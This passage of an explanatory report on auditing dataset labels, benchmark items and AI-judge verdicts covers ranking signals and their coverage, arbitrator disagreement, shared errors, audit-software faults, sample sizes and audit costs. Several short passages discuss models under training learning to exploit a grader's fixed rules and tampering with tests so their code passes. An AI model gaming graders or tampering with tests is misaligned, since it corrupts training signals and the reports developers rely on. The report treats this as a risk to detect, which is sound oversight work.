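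More elaborate methods estimate each labeller's ability and each item's difficulty together. One of them, GLAD, had 81.5% precision in the top 200 when Land and Bikel applied it to the answers of their 114 models. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) notes that item response theory can also identify patterns typical of careless answering or cheating. Both studies used AI models in place of human labellers, so they don't show how well these methods would find careless people.

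### What a clean list leaves below it

The 95% and 84% figures measure precision, the share of checked items that are faulty. They do not measure coverage, the share of all faulty items that the list contains, so a list with high precision at the top can still miss most of the errors.

Two of the studies contain enough information to estimate coverage.

| Signal | Items flagged | Faulty among those flagged | Faulty elsewhere | Estimated coverage |
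|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response patterns in seven benchmarks | 874 of 19,164 | 81% | 3% of unflagged items | 56% |
| Influence between similar records in HH-RLHF | 450 of 8,552 | 31.5% | 18.4% of a random sample | 9% |

For the response patterns, "faulty" includes items with no single best answer. The 874 flagged items contained about 710 faulty ones, but the other 18,290 contained about 550 more. The top 200 contained only around 15% of all faulty items. In HH-RLHF, the flagged records included about 140 errors out of nearly 1,600.

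Coverage also depends on how much of the list the auditor checks. Earlier reviewers had identified 88 invalid questions among 997 in GSM8K, a test of school mathematics. Even a list of 50 questions that were all invalid would have covered only 57% of them. Truong and colleagues found 16 invalid questions that the earlier review had missed, so the true coverage would have been lower.

They also found that different statistics flagged different faulty questions. Checking every question that any of the statistics flagged eventually found more errors than checking only those that all of them flagged, but it took more work. A developer who mainly wants to remove errors quickly can therefore require agreement, while one who needs to know that few serious errors remain should check the longer list, even though it contains more false alarms.

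### Who checks the auditor

The usefulness of a ranked list depends on the decisions made from it. Song and colleagues asked Gemini 3.1 Pro, Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4.8 to judge the same cases from the HH-RLHF test set. Each case paired a flagged record with the similar record that contradicted it most. All three models agreed in only 48% of cases.

Some of that agreement would be expected by chance. Gemini found a wrong label in 38% of cases, Llama in 35% and Claude in 25%. If each had chosen cases at random at those rates, all three would have agreed about 33% of the time.

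The disagreement seems to come partly from different standards, with some arbitrators calling a label wrong only on stronger evidence. Gemini was fairly consistent with itself, repeating its verdict in 90 of the 99 training-set cases it judged twice. In the test set, Gemini alone confirmed 191 faulty records, but all three arbitrators confirmed only 38. A developer could therefore report very different error rates from the same data, depending on which arbitrator it used and how much agreement it required.

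The comparison between flagged and random records is more reliable than either rate, because the same arbitrator judged both groups. Three other models also tended to agree with the arbitrators. They disagreed with the human labels about 37% of the time across the whole test set, but 87% to 95% of the time on the records that all three arbitrators had rejected. The labels may have been wrong or, as Song and colleagues acknowledge, language models may share judgments that people don't. Asking human experts to judge a sample without seeing the arbitrators' verdicts would help distinguish the two explanations.

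### Errors that every signal misses

Signals based on disagreement fail when everyone makes the same mistake. In the earlier example, two people each made 100 independent mistakes in 1,000 labels and disagreed on about 180 answers. Suppose instead that half of each person's mistakes come from a belief they share, such as that a confident answer is probably correct. They will disagree on only about 95 answers, so their labels will look more reliable, but the number they both get wrong will rise from 10 to about 53.

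The other signals have the same weakness. If strong models share a misconception with whoever wrote an answer key, the item will have a normal response pattern. If annotators apply a mistaken rule to every similar prompt, each label will match the others, and a labeller who applies the correct rule will look like the outlier. An AI auditor trained on much the same text may accept the labels for the same reason the annotators did.

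Complete agreement among models can hide labelling errors, as a small example from Land and Bikel shows. Their method gets no information from items on which every model gives the same answer, so they removed such items before the analysis. On 27 of the removed items, every generative model had rejected the benchmark's answer. They checked all 27 by hand and judged 22 to be mislabelled and the other five to be matters of taste. Ranking items by the number of rejections would have put these 27 first, but it would not reveal an item where every model had accepted a wrong answer.

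Using a more varied group of models helps. Truong and colleagues recommend 60 to 80 models from at least ten organisations, because models with similar training can make similar mistakes. But variety cannot remove an error that nearly all models have learned from the same sources.

An auditor is more likely to expose a shared error by using a different kind of evidence, such as running the code, consulting the original document or asking someone with knowledge that the labellers lacked. For example, a native Thai speaker reviewed questions from a Thai exam, including one that asked for the number of nouns in a passage. The correct answer was seven, but the software that read the scanned exam had apparently misread the Thai numeral for seven as the similar one for three. Comparing the question with the original exam, one of the few label checks that is actually source data verification, would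 have revealed the error immediately.

### When the audit itself goes wrong

Even a good auditor can reach the wrong conclusion if the audit software is faulty. Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) documented this in *Auditing the Audit*. They tested five safety benchmarks by editing the questions and measuring whether two models' scores changed when they should, and faults in their own software repeatedly produced numbers that looked plausible.

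They group the faults into five types:

- Some edits never reached the models. One kind of edit changed a field that the scoring program did not read, so the models seemed perfectly stable because they had received the original questions.
- The program that extracted answers could read only 44% of one model's responses to a truthfulness test. It marked the rest wrong.
- Some scoring did not match the benchmark's purpose. A score of 99% on a test of stereotypes looked like excellent fairness, but actually meant that the model nearly always preferred the stereotype.
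- The calculation of uncertainty treated the original and edited versions of a question as unrelated, which made the margins of error unreliable.
- The same measure meant different things on different benchmarks. On a test of social bias, an unchanged score could mean that the model was fair or that the test was not working.

One fault appeared during a repair. The new scoring program looked for two particular words among the model's 50 most likely next words, and when it found neither, it defaulted to the more common answer. Li and colleagues noticed the fault only when they inspected the raw probabilities behind the scores.

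This was a small study of a different kind of audit, so it doesn't show how often label audits fail. But a label audit could easily have a similar fault. For example, if the auditor's form opened with the original label already selected, a tired auditor might confirm hundreds of labels without really judging them, and the labels would appear excellent.

Li and colleagues recommend publishing a log of every fault found in an audit, including what readers would have believed before the repair and how much the result changed. They also recommend a test that fails on the old software and passes on the new. Planted errors would serve a similar purpose in a label audit.

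### Keeping part of the audit random

The low coverage of these lists is a strong reason to check some labels at random as well. The triggers in TEMPER, the study of visits to trial sites, missed many sites with serious problems, and a label audit that checks only the top of a ranked list likewise misses any wrong labels further down.

A random sample also shows how well the signals work. Song and colleagues found faults in 31.5% of the flagged HH-RLHF records, compared with 18.4% of a random sample. Without that comparison, they could have mistaken a modest improvement for a large one. Random checks can also reveal a kind of error that nobody had thought to look for, and the developer can then add a signal for it.

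Auditors should receive the random and targeted labels mixed together, with nothing to show which are which. An auditor who knows that a label is suspicious may look harder for a fault or settle doubtful cases against it. Mixing also makes the comparison between the two groups fairer, but it does not correct a weakness that affects both, such as the failure to recognise errors, which spoiled the early FrontierMath estimates.

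Random checks are also harder to avoid than predictable ones. If annotators learn that the auditor checks labels completed in under 20 seconds, a careless annotator can choose an answer at once and wait out the 20 seconds before submitting it. If the auditor instead checks a random 2% of all labels, someone who invents 200 labels has only about a 2% chance that none of them will be checked.

A model can also adapt to a fixed rule without being told that the rule exists. If an audit corrects the rewards only for long answers, flawed short answers will keep their rewards and become more common. In experiments by Egashira and colleagues, models soon learned to avoid a format that the grader always rejected.

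Random checks alone will not stop this. In the earlier worked example, a flawed style passed 95% of the time and correct code only 60%. If auditors checked 2% of the passes and cancelled every flawed one they found, the flawed style would still pass about 93% of the time and keep spreading. They would have to check about 37% of passes to remove its advantage. A small random sample is therefore mainly useful for finding the flaw early, so that the developer can repair the grader before training goes much further.

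## How many labels to check, and when to check them all

The right size for a random sample depends on what the developer wants to learn. Measuring a common error takes fewer than 2,000 labels, but finding a rare one can take 30,000.

### Sample sizes for common and rare errors

Suppose a developer expects about 5% of the labels to be wrong and wants to estimate the true rate to within one percentage point, with 95% confidence. The standard formula is

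n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / d²

Here n is the number of labels to check, p is the expected error rate and d is the margin of error. With p = 0.05 and d = 0.01, the developer has to check 1,825 labels. Doubling the margin to 0.02 divides the sample by four, to about 460.

The total number of labels, N, isn't in the formula because it matters only when the sample is a large part of the total. In that case the developer can check fewer labels: n / (1 + (n − 1)/N).

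| Total labels | Labels to check for a margin of one point |
|---|---|
| 500 | 393 |
| 10,000 | 1,544 |
| 100,000 | 1,793 |
| 10 million | 1,825 |

Going from 100,000 labels to 10 million adds only 32 checks. But a developer with 500 labels would have to check almost 80% of them, and might as well check them all.

If an audit of n labels finds no errors, the highest plausible error rate is about 3/n, again with 95% confidence. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 300 labels with no errors, the limit is 1%, because if 1% of all the labels were wrong, a random sample of 300 would have no errors only about 5% of the time. One error in 300 raises the limit to 1.6%, and three errors raise it to 2.6%.

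Similar arithmetic gives the sample needed to see a rare error at least once. If the error affects a share q of the labels,

chance of seeing it = 1 − (1 − q)^n

If an error affects one label in 10,000, an auditor needs to check about 30,000 labels to have a 95% chance of finding at least one case. The 1,825 labels that measure the overall error rate well would have only a 17% chance of including one. If the auditor recognises just 60% of such errors, the number of checks needed rises to about 50,000.

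### Labels that come from the same labeller

A careless annotator's labels tend to share the same faults, so 100 labels from one person say less about a whole dataset than one label from each of 100 people. Survey statisticians allow for this by multiplying the sample size by the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of labels checked per labeller, and ρ is the correlation between errors in two labels from the same labeller. If all labellers make mistakes equally often, ρ is zero. Suppose one labeller in ten gets 20% of labels wrong and the others get one in 30 wrong. The overall error rate is then 5%, and ρ is about 0.053. An auditor who picks labellers at random and checks 20 labels from each has a design effect of 2 and needs 3,650 labels instead of 1,825. With 100 labels from each, the design effect is 6.2 and the auditor needs more than 11,000 labels.

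This penalty applies only when the auditor checks some labellers and skips others. If the audit covers every labeller in proportion to their output, differences between them no longer add to the uncertainty, and 1,825 labels are enough. Taking a few labels from everyone is therefore usually better.

Doing so also exposes poor labellers. Someone who errs 20% of the time has about a 99% chance (1 − 0.8^20) of making at least one mistake in 20 labels. But one mistake is weak evidence, since about half of the good labellers in the example would also make at least one. Two or more mistakes are a better trigger for a closer look, because about 93% of the poor labellers would make that many but only 14% of the good ones. Checking another 50 labels from each labeller flagged this way would usually separate the two groups.

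Automated verdicts can also be correlated. If one faulty set of tests grades every attempt at a programming problem, all the verdicts on that problem may share the fault. If an auditor checks 100 verdicts from each of 20 problems and ρ is 0.5, the design effect is 50.5, so the 2,000 verdicts are worth about 40 independent ones. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), an AI judge decided which of 65,704 pairs of review comments made similar points. The comments concerned only 82 scientific papers, so the researchers calculated their margins of error by repeatedly resampling whole papers instead of single pairs.

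### Combining random and targeted checks

A developer who checks both suspicious and random labels can't simply pool the results, because the suspicious ones would inflate the error rate. The remedy is to weight each error by the inverse of π, the probability that the audit would select that label:

estimated errors in the dataset = sum of 1/π over all the errors found

Suppose risk signals flag 500 of 10,000 labels. An auditor checks all 500 and finds 150 wrong, then checks a random 475 of the other 9,500 and finds 19 wrong. Pooling the two groups gives 169 errors in 975 labels, or 17.3%. But the auditor checked every flagged label and only 1 in 20 of the others, so the 19 errors must be multiplied by 20. The weighted estimate is 150 + 19 × 20 = 530 errors in 10,000 labels, or 5.3%.

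Nearly all the uncertainty in that figure comes from the 19 errors in the random sample, because each one stands for 20 labels. The true rate could reasonably be anywhere from 3.7% to 6.9%.

The method works only if the developer knows each label's probability of selection. FrontierMath has an error-bounty programme, which Besiroglu and colleagues said they would expand. A bounty can find errors that hired reviewers miss, but nobody knows how likely an outsider is to examine any particular problem. A developer can still correct the errors that outsiders report, count each one once, and use a random sample to estimate how many errors the remaining problems contain.

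### Correcting for errors the auditor misses

All these estimates assume that the auditor is always right. The formula that corrects a score for an imperfect grader, which epidemiologists call the Rogan–Gladen estimator, can also correct an error rate for an imperfect auditor:

true error rate = (rate found − f) / (s − f)

Here s is the auditor's sensitivity and f is the share of correct labels that the auditor wrongly marks as errors. Suppose an auditor marks 5% of labels as errors and s is 60%. The true error rate is about 6.8% if f is 1%, but only about 1.8% if f is 4%. When errors are rare, a small mistake in estimating f can change the calculated error rate more than a large mistake in estimating s.

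The judge in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* recognised 61 of 70 similar pairs and wrongly matched 3 of 94 others. Correcting for those error rates would turn an observed rate of 10% into 8.1%. The researchers treated any observed rate below 3.2%, the judge's rate of false matches, as zero. Three false matches in 94 are consistent with a true rate of about 1% to 9%, so the researchers also varied the judge's error rates when they calculated their margins of error.

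FrontierMath's early reviewers seem to have caught between an eighth and a sixth of the errors that the 2026 revision addressed, if their sample was representative and they raised no false alarms. But the early estimate of 7% counted only serious faults, so it may be fairer to compare it with the third of problems that Epoch AI's first AI-assisted review flagged for "fatal errors". On that basis, the reviewers caught about a fifth of the serious errors.

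Planting known errors could have revealed this in 2024. Suppose Epoch AI had planted 50 errors and the reviewers had caught 10. Their sensitivity would have been 20%, with a 95% interval from 11% to 33%, and correcting for that would have turned the 7% estimate into a range from 21% to 62%. That range is very wide, but it would have shown that 7% was far too low. Real errors are often subtler than planted ones, and if that were true here, even this range would be too low.

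The correction fails completely if the auditor finds nothing. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, compared human review with an automatic quality gate for their company's food-ordering assistant. In 100 test conversations, people confirmed 23 defects and the gate flagged none. By the rule of three, the gate's sensitivity was at most 13%, and it may well have been zero. With a sensitivity of zero, the formula gives 0/0, which is consistent with any number of defects.

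The gate failed because nobody had connected it to the AI judge that scored the conversations. The judge noted a suspected bug in 125 of 220 conversations, but the gate could mark a conversation as failed only if the assistant stopped responding or broke a fixed rule. This example comes from one company's product, but it is a good reason to test any audit that reports no errors by adding some known errors to the material it checks.

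### Correcting many automated labels with a few expert ones

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) uses a small set of expert labels to correct a much larger set of automated ones:

estimate = automated rate on all items − (automated rate − expert rate) on a random sample

Suppose an AI judge passes 80% of 10 million answers, and experts recheck a random sample of 1,000. They find that the judge wrongly passed 70 of these and wrongly failed 20, so it overstated the pass rate by five points, and the corrected estimate is 75%.

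| Method, with 1,000 expert labels | Margin of error |
|---|---|
| Expert labels alone | ±2.7 points |
| Rogan–Gladen, with the judge's error rates estimated from the same labels | ±2.4 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | ±1.8 points |

Without the judge, the experts would have to label more than twice as many answers to reach the same precision. PPI is more precise because the sample is only used to estimate the difference between the judge and the experts, who agree on 91% of the answers. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the formulas for these margins and proves that PPI is always more precise than Rogan–Gladen in large samples.

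A poor judge can make plain PPI worse than ignoring the judge. If the judge and the experts disagreed on 25% of the answers instead of 9%, with the same five-point bias, the margin would be ±3.1 points. PPI++, a refined version, avoids this by giving the judge less weight the worse its verdicts predict the experts'. With a useless judge, it returns the experts' average.

PPI's main drawback is that the developer needs new expert labels for every model. The Rogan–Gladen correction lets a developer reuse a judge's error rates, but this is safe only if the judge is equally accurate on each model, and Fiedler found that it often isn't. More expert labels can make estimates much more precise. For one of the judges in Fiedler's mathematics comparison, doubling the number of expert labels narrowed the PPI++ interval for the gap between two models from about 14 points to 8.

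Both methods treat the experts as correct. If the experts and the judge share a mistaken belief, they agree on the affected answers, so the correction leaves the mistake in place.

### Three audit plans

The plans below are illustrations. They assume an auditor's time costs $100 an hour and an AI review costs 1 cent for a pair of answers, 5 cents for an attempt at a programming problem and $1 for a set of tests. Real prices vary widely.

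| | 500-item safety evaluation | 100,000 preference pairs | 10 million automated verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checked in full | Every verdict, by two people working independently | Every pair, by an AI reviewer | All 10,000 sets of tests, by AI agents |
| Sampled | 50 verdicts on which both people agreed, by a third person | 20 random pairs from each of 200 labellers, plus the 2,000 pairs with the highest priority | 50,000 random verdicts by an AI reviewer, with experts checking 2,000 of them and up to 500 flagged ones |
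| Escalation | The third person overturns an agreed verdict, or the first two miss more than two of 25 planted errors | A labeller makes two mistakes in 20, or the errors favour longer answers | An expert confirms one case of tampering, or wrong passes become more common during training |
| Rough cost | $21,000 | $42,000 | $54,000 |

Suppose the model fails the safety evaluation if more than 1% of its 500 answers are harmful. Six harmful answers are then enough to fail it, so a few wrong verdicts can decide the outcome. At ten minutes per verdict, two people need about 167 hours in total to check all 500. The third person, using evidence the other two did not have, spends 20 minutes on each disagreement, estimated at up to 50, and on each of the 50 agreed verdicts. If escalation is needed, the third person also reviews the remaining 400 verdicts, which adds about $13,000.

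Complicated tasks cost much more to check. According to *Every benchmark is broken*, people spent an average of three hours reviewing each task in Terminal-Bench 2. At that rate, 500 items would take 1,500 hours and cost $150,000 at $100 an hour.

Even perfect labels can't make up for having too few test items. If the model gives no harmful answers in 500 attempts, the rule of three puts the 95% upper confidence limit on the true rate at about 0.6%. A developer who has promised a rate below 0.5% therefore needs a larger test.

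Checking the 4,000 random preference pairs measures a 5% error rate to within about 0.7 percentage points. At three minutes a pair, checking these and the 2,000 high-priority pairs takes 300 hours. If 20 of the 200 labellers get one pair in five wrong and the others get one in 30 wrong, the two-mistake trigger will flag about 44 labellers, including nearly all the poor ones. Checking 50 more pairs from each flagged labeller takes another 110 hours. The developer can then have the worst labellers' pairs relabelled. Having people check all 100,000 pairs once would take 5,000 hours and cost $500,000.

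The direction of the errors matters as much as their number, because a reward model can learn a consistent bias. An error rate of 5% would give about 200 errors in the random sample. If the better answer is longer in half of all pairs, about 100 of those errors should favour the longer answer if mistakes are random. More than about 114 would suggest a bias towards length, and the developer should investigate the guidelines as well as individual labellers.

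The automated verdicts come from tests that grade a model's code during training, with about 1,000 verdicts for each of 10,000 problems. One faulty set of tests can spoil all 1,000 verdicts on its problem, so money is better spent inspecting every set of tests than a large share of the verdicts. The 2,000 verdicts for the experts should also each come from a different problem.

The developer should spread the sample over the whole of training, since an exploitable error can be rare at first and common later. If training is divided into 20 stages, the AI reviewer checks 2,500 verdicts in each. A flawed style that makes up one verdict in 1,000 has a 92% chance of appearing in a stage's sample. If the reviewer recognises each instance 60% of the time, it has a 78% chance of catching the style at that stage. After an expert confirms a case of tampering, the developer can pause training on that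 problem and have a program search all 10 million verdicts for the same trick.

Most of the $54,000 pays for experts. All the AI review costs $12,500, and the whole audit costs about half a cent per verdict.

### When to check every label

Checking a label is worthwhile if the harm it is likely to prevent exceeds its price:

price of the check < chance of error × auditor sensitivity × harm if the error stands

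Suppose a three-minute human check costs $5, 1% of the labels are wrong, and the auditor catches 80% of errors. Checking every label is then worth the cost if the average error does more than $625 of harm. For an AI check that costs 1 cent and catches 60% of errors, the threshold is about $1.67, though the time people spend on false alarms will raise it. Developers can rarely estimate harm reliably in dollars, but the gap between the two thresholds explains why a cheap reviewer can change the decision about whether to check every label.

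A set of a few hundred labels is usually worth checking in full, because a sample large enough to give a precise estimate would include most of them anyway. Full checking also makes sense when a program can do it with little extra work, for example by running a known correct solution through every set of tests or searching for code that changed a test file. If a score falls close to a limit that decides whether the developer can release a model, the developer should check every verdict that could move the score across that limit.

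Errors that are very rare but very harmful are harder to deal with. In *Low stakes alignment*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano calls a situation low-stakes if "we care very little about any small number of decisions". In such a situation, only the system's average behaviour over a long period matters, and its developers can collect new data and retrain it before anything irreversible happens. Sampling works well here because it measures averages, and retraining can correct errors that the first sample missed.

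Christiano's formal version compares the system with an aligned one that makes the same series of decisions. The total shortfall should grow no faster than

D × k × √T

where D is the most harm a single decision can do, k is the number of decisions the system makes before its developers can retrain it on the results, and T is the total number of decisions. Because of the square root, making 100 times as many decisions allows only ten times as much total harm, so the average harm per decision falls to a tenth. Mathematicians can prove such a bound for simple kinds of training. Christiano expects something similar to hold for neural networks but doesn't claim a proof.

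The bound is useful only if D × k is small compared with everything at stake. A slow audit makes this less likely because it effectively increases k. If auditors take three months to report a fault, the system keeps making decisions for those three months before anyone can correct it, even if retraining takes only a day.

In a high-stakes situation, D alone is too large to accept. For example, a developer might use a safety evaluation to decide whether to publish a model's weights, and published weights cannot be taken back. One false "harmless" verdict in 10,000 labels would barely affect the average and would probably not appear in a sample of 1,825. If one such verdict could lead to the release of a dangerous model, the developer should have every "harmless" verdict checked before publishing the weights.

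Low stakes don't guarantee safety either. Christiano points out that a situation can deteriorate through thousands of small steps that people don't understand. A sample would include plenty of those steps, but an auditor who couldn't recognise the problem would approve them all.

### Full automated checking with human samples

Full checking was wasteful in clinical trials largely because people had to do it. AI review is already much cheaper, and Epoch AI estimates that the cost of a fixed level of AI performance has been falling about 13-fold a year. At that rate, reviewing 100,000 pairs would have cost about $13,000 a year ago, compared with $1,000 today at 1 cent each. Developers won't get the whole saving if they need stronger reviewers to check stronger models. Budgets also still matter. Even Wang and colleagues write that cost limited how many benchmark tasks their AI agents could cover.

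AI agents used by Wang and colleagues found 39 of the 57 faults (68%) that other people had already identified in three benchmarks. These benchmarks had answers or tests to check against, and the researchers excluded benchmarks with inherently subjective evaluation, so the agents might do worse on labels for harmfulness or taste.

Human review isn't clearly a safer alternative. Terminal-Bench 2 received three hours of human review per task, yet its maintainers later proposed fixes to 22 tasks.

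AI review can also leave people far fewer items to check. In the MMLU study that EconoTimes reported, the models' answers left only 1.3% of the questions in dispute.

For an evaluation, people should still confirm what the AI flags, as they did for FrontierMath. Wang and colleagues report that removing the flagged tasks raised average scores on SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2 by 9.9% and 9.6% and changed the rankings of models. Much of the increase may be a genuine correction. But an AI reviewer might flag a task because it is hard, and deleting it would make models look better than they are.

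The larger risk is that the AI reviewer makes the same mistakes as the original labeller. Suppose 5,000 of 100,000 labels are wrong. Of these, 3,000 are random slips, and 2,000 come from a mistaken belief of the labeller's that leads to errors the AI reviewer mostly makes too. The reviewer catches 90% of the slips but only 10% of the shared errors, and wrongly flags 3% of the correct labels. People then check every flagged label and correct the real errors.

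| | Before the review | After the review |
|---|---|---|
| Random slips | 3,000 | 300 |
| Shared errors | 2,000 | 1,800 |
| Total errors | 5,000 | 2,100 |
| Shared errors as a part of the total | 40% | 86% |

At the earlier prices, this costs about $30,000, or roughly $10 per corrected error. Having people check every label would cost about $125 per corrected error if they caught 80% of the errors. But most of the remaining errors follow a pattern, so a model trained on these labels could still learn the mistaken belief.

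Zhang and colleagues found this kind of pattern in the problems their AI judge failed to report properly. The judge could score a conversation only for intent, brand voice and personalisation, and half of the 30 recurring problems that people confirmed, such as losing track of the customer's order, fit none of these categories. In one test, a customer with a full cart mentioned a dairy allergy and then asked to confirm the order anyway. The judge recorded cases like this under brand voice. More reviews with the same scoring form would have produced more labels in the wrong category.

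Human auditors therefore need to check a random sample of the labels that the AI reviewer passed, as well as those it flagged. In the example, 1,000 passed labels would contain about 22 errors, which is enough to show that the review missed a lot. If the auditors share the mistaken belief and have no independent evidence, they will find only about three of the 22 and conclude that the labels are nearly free of errors.
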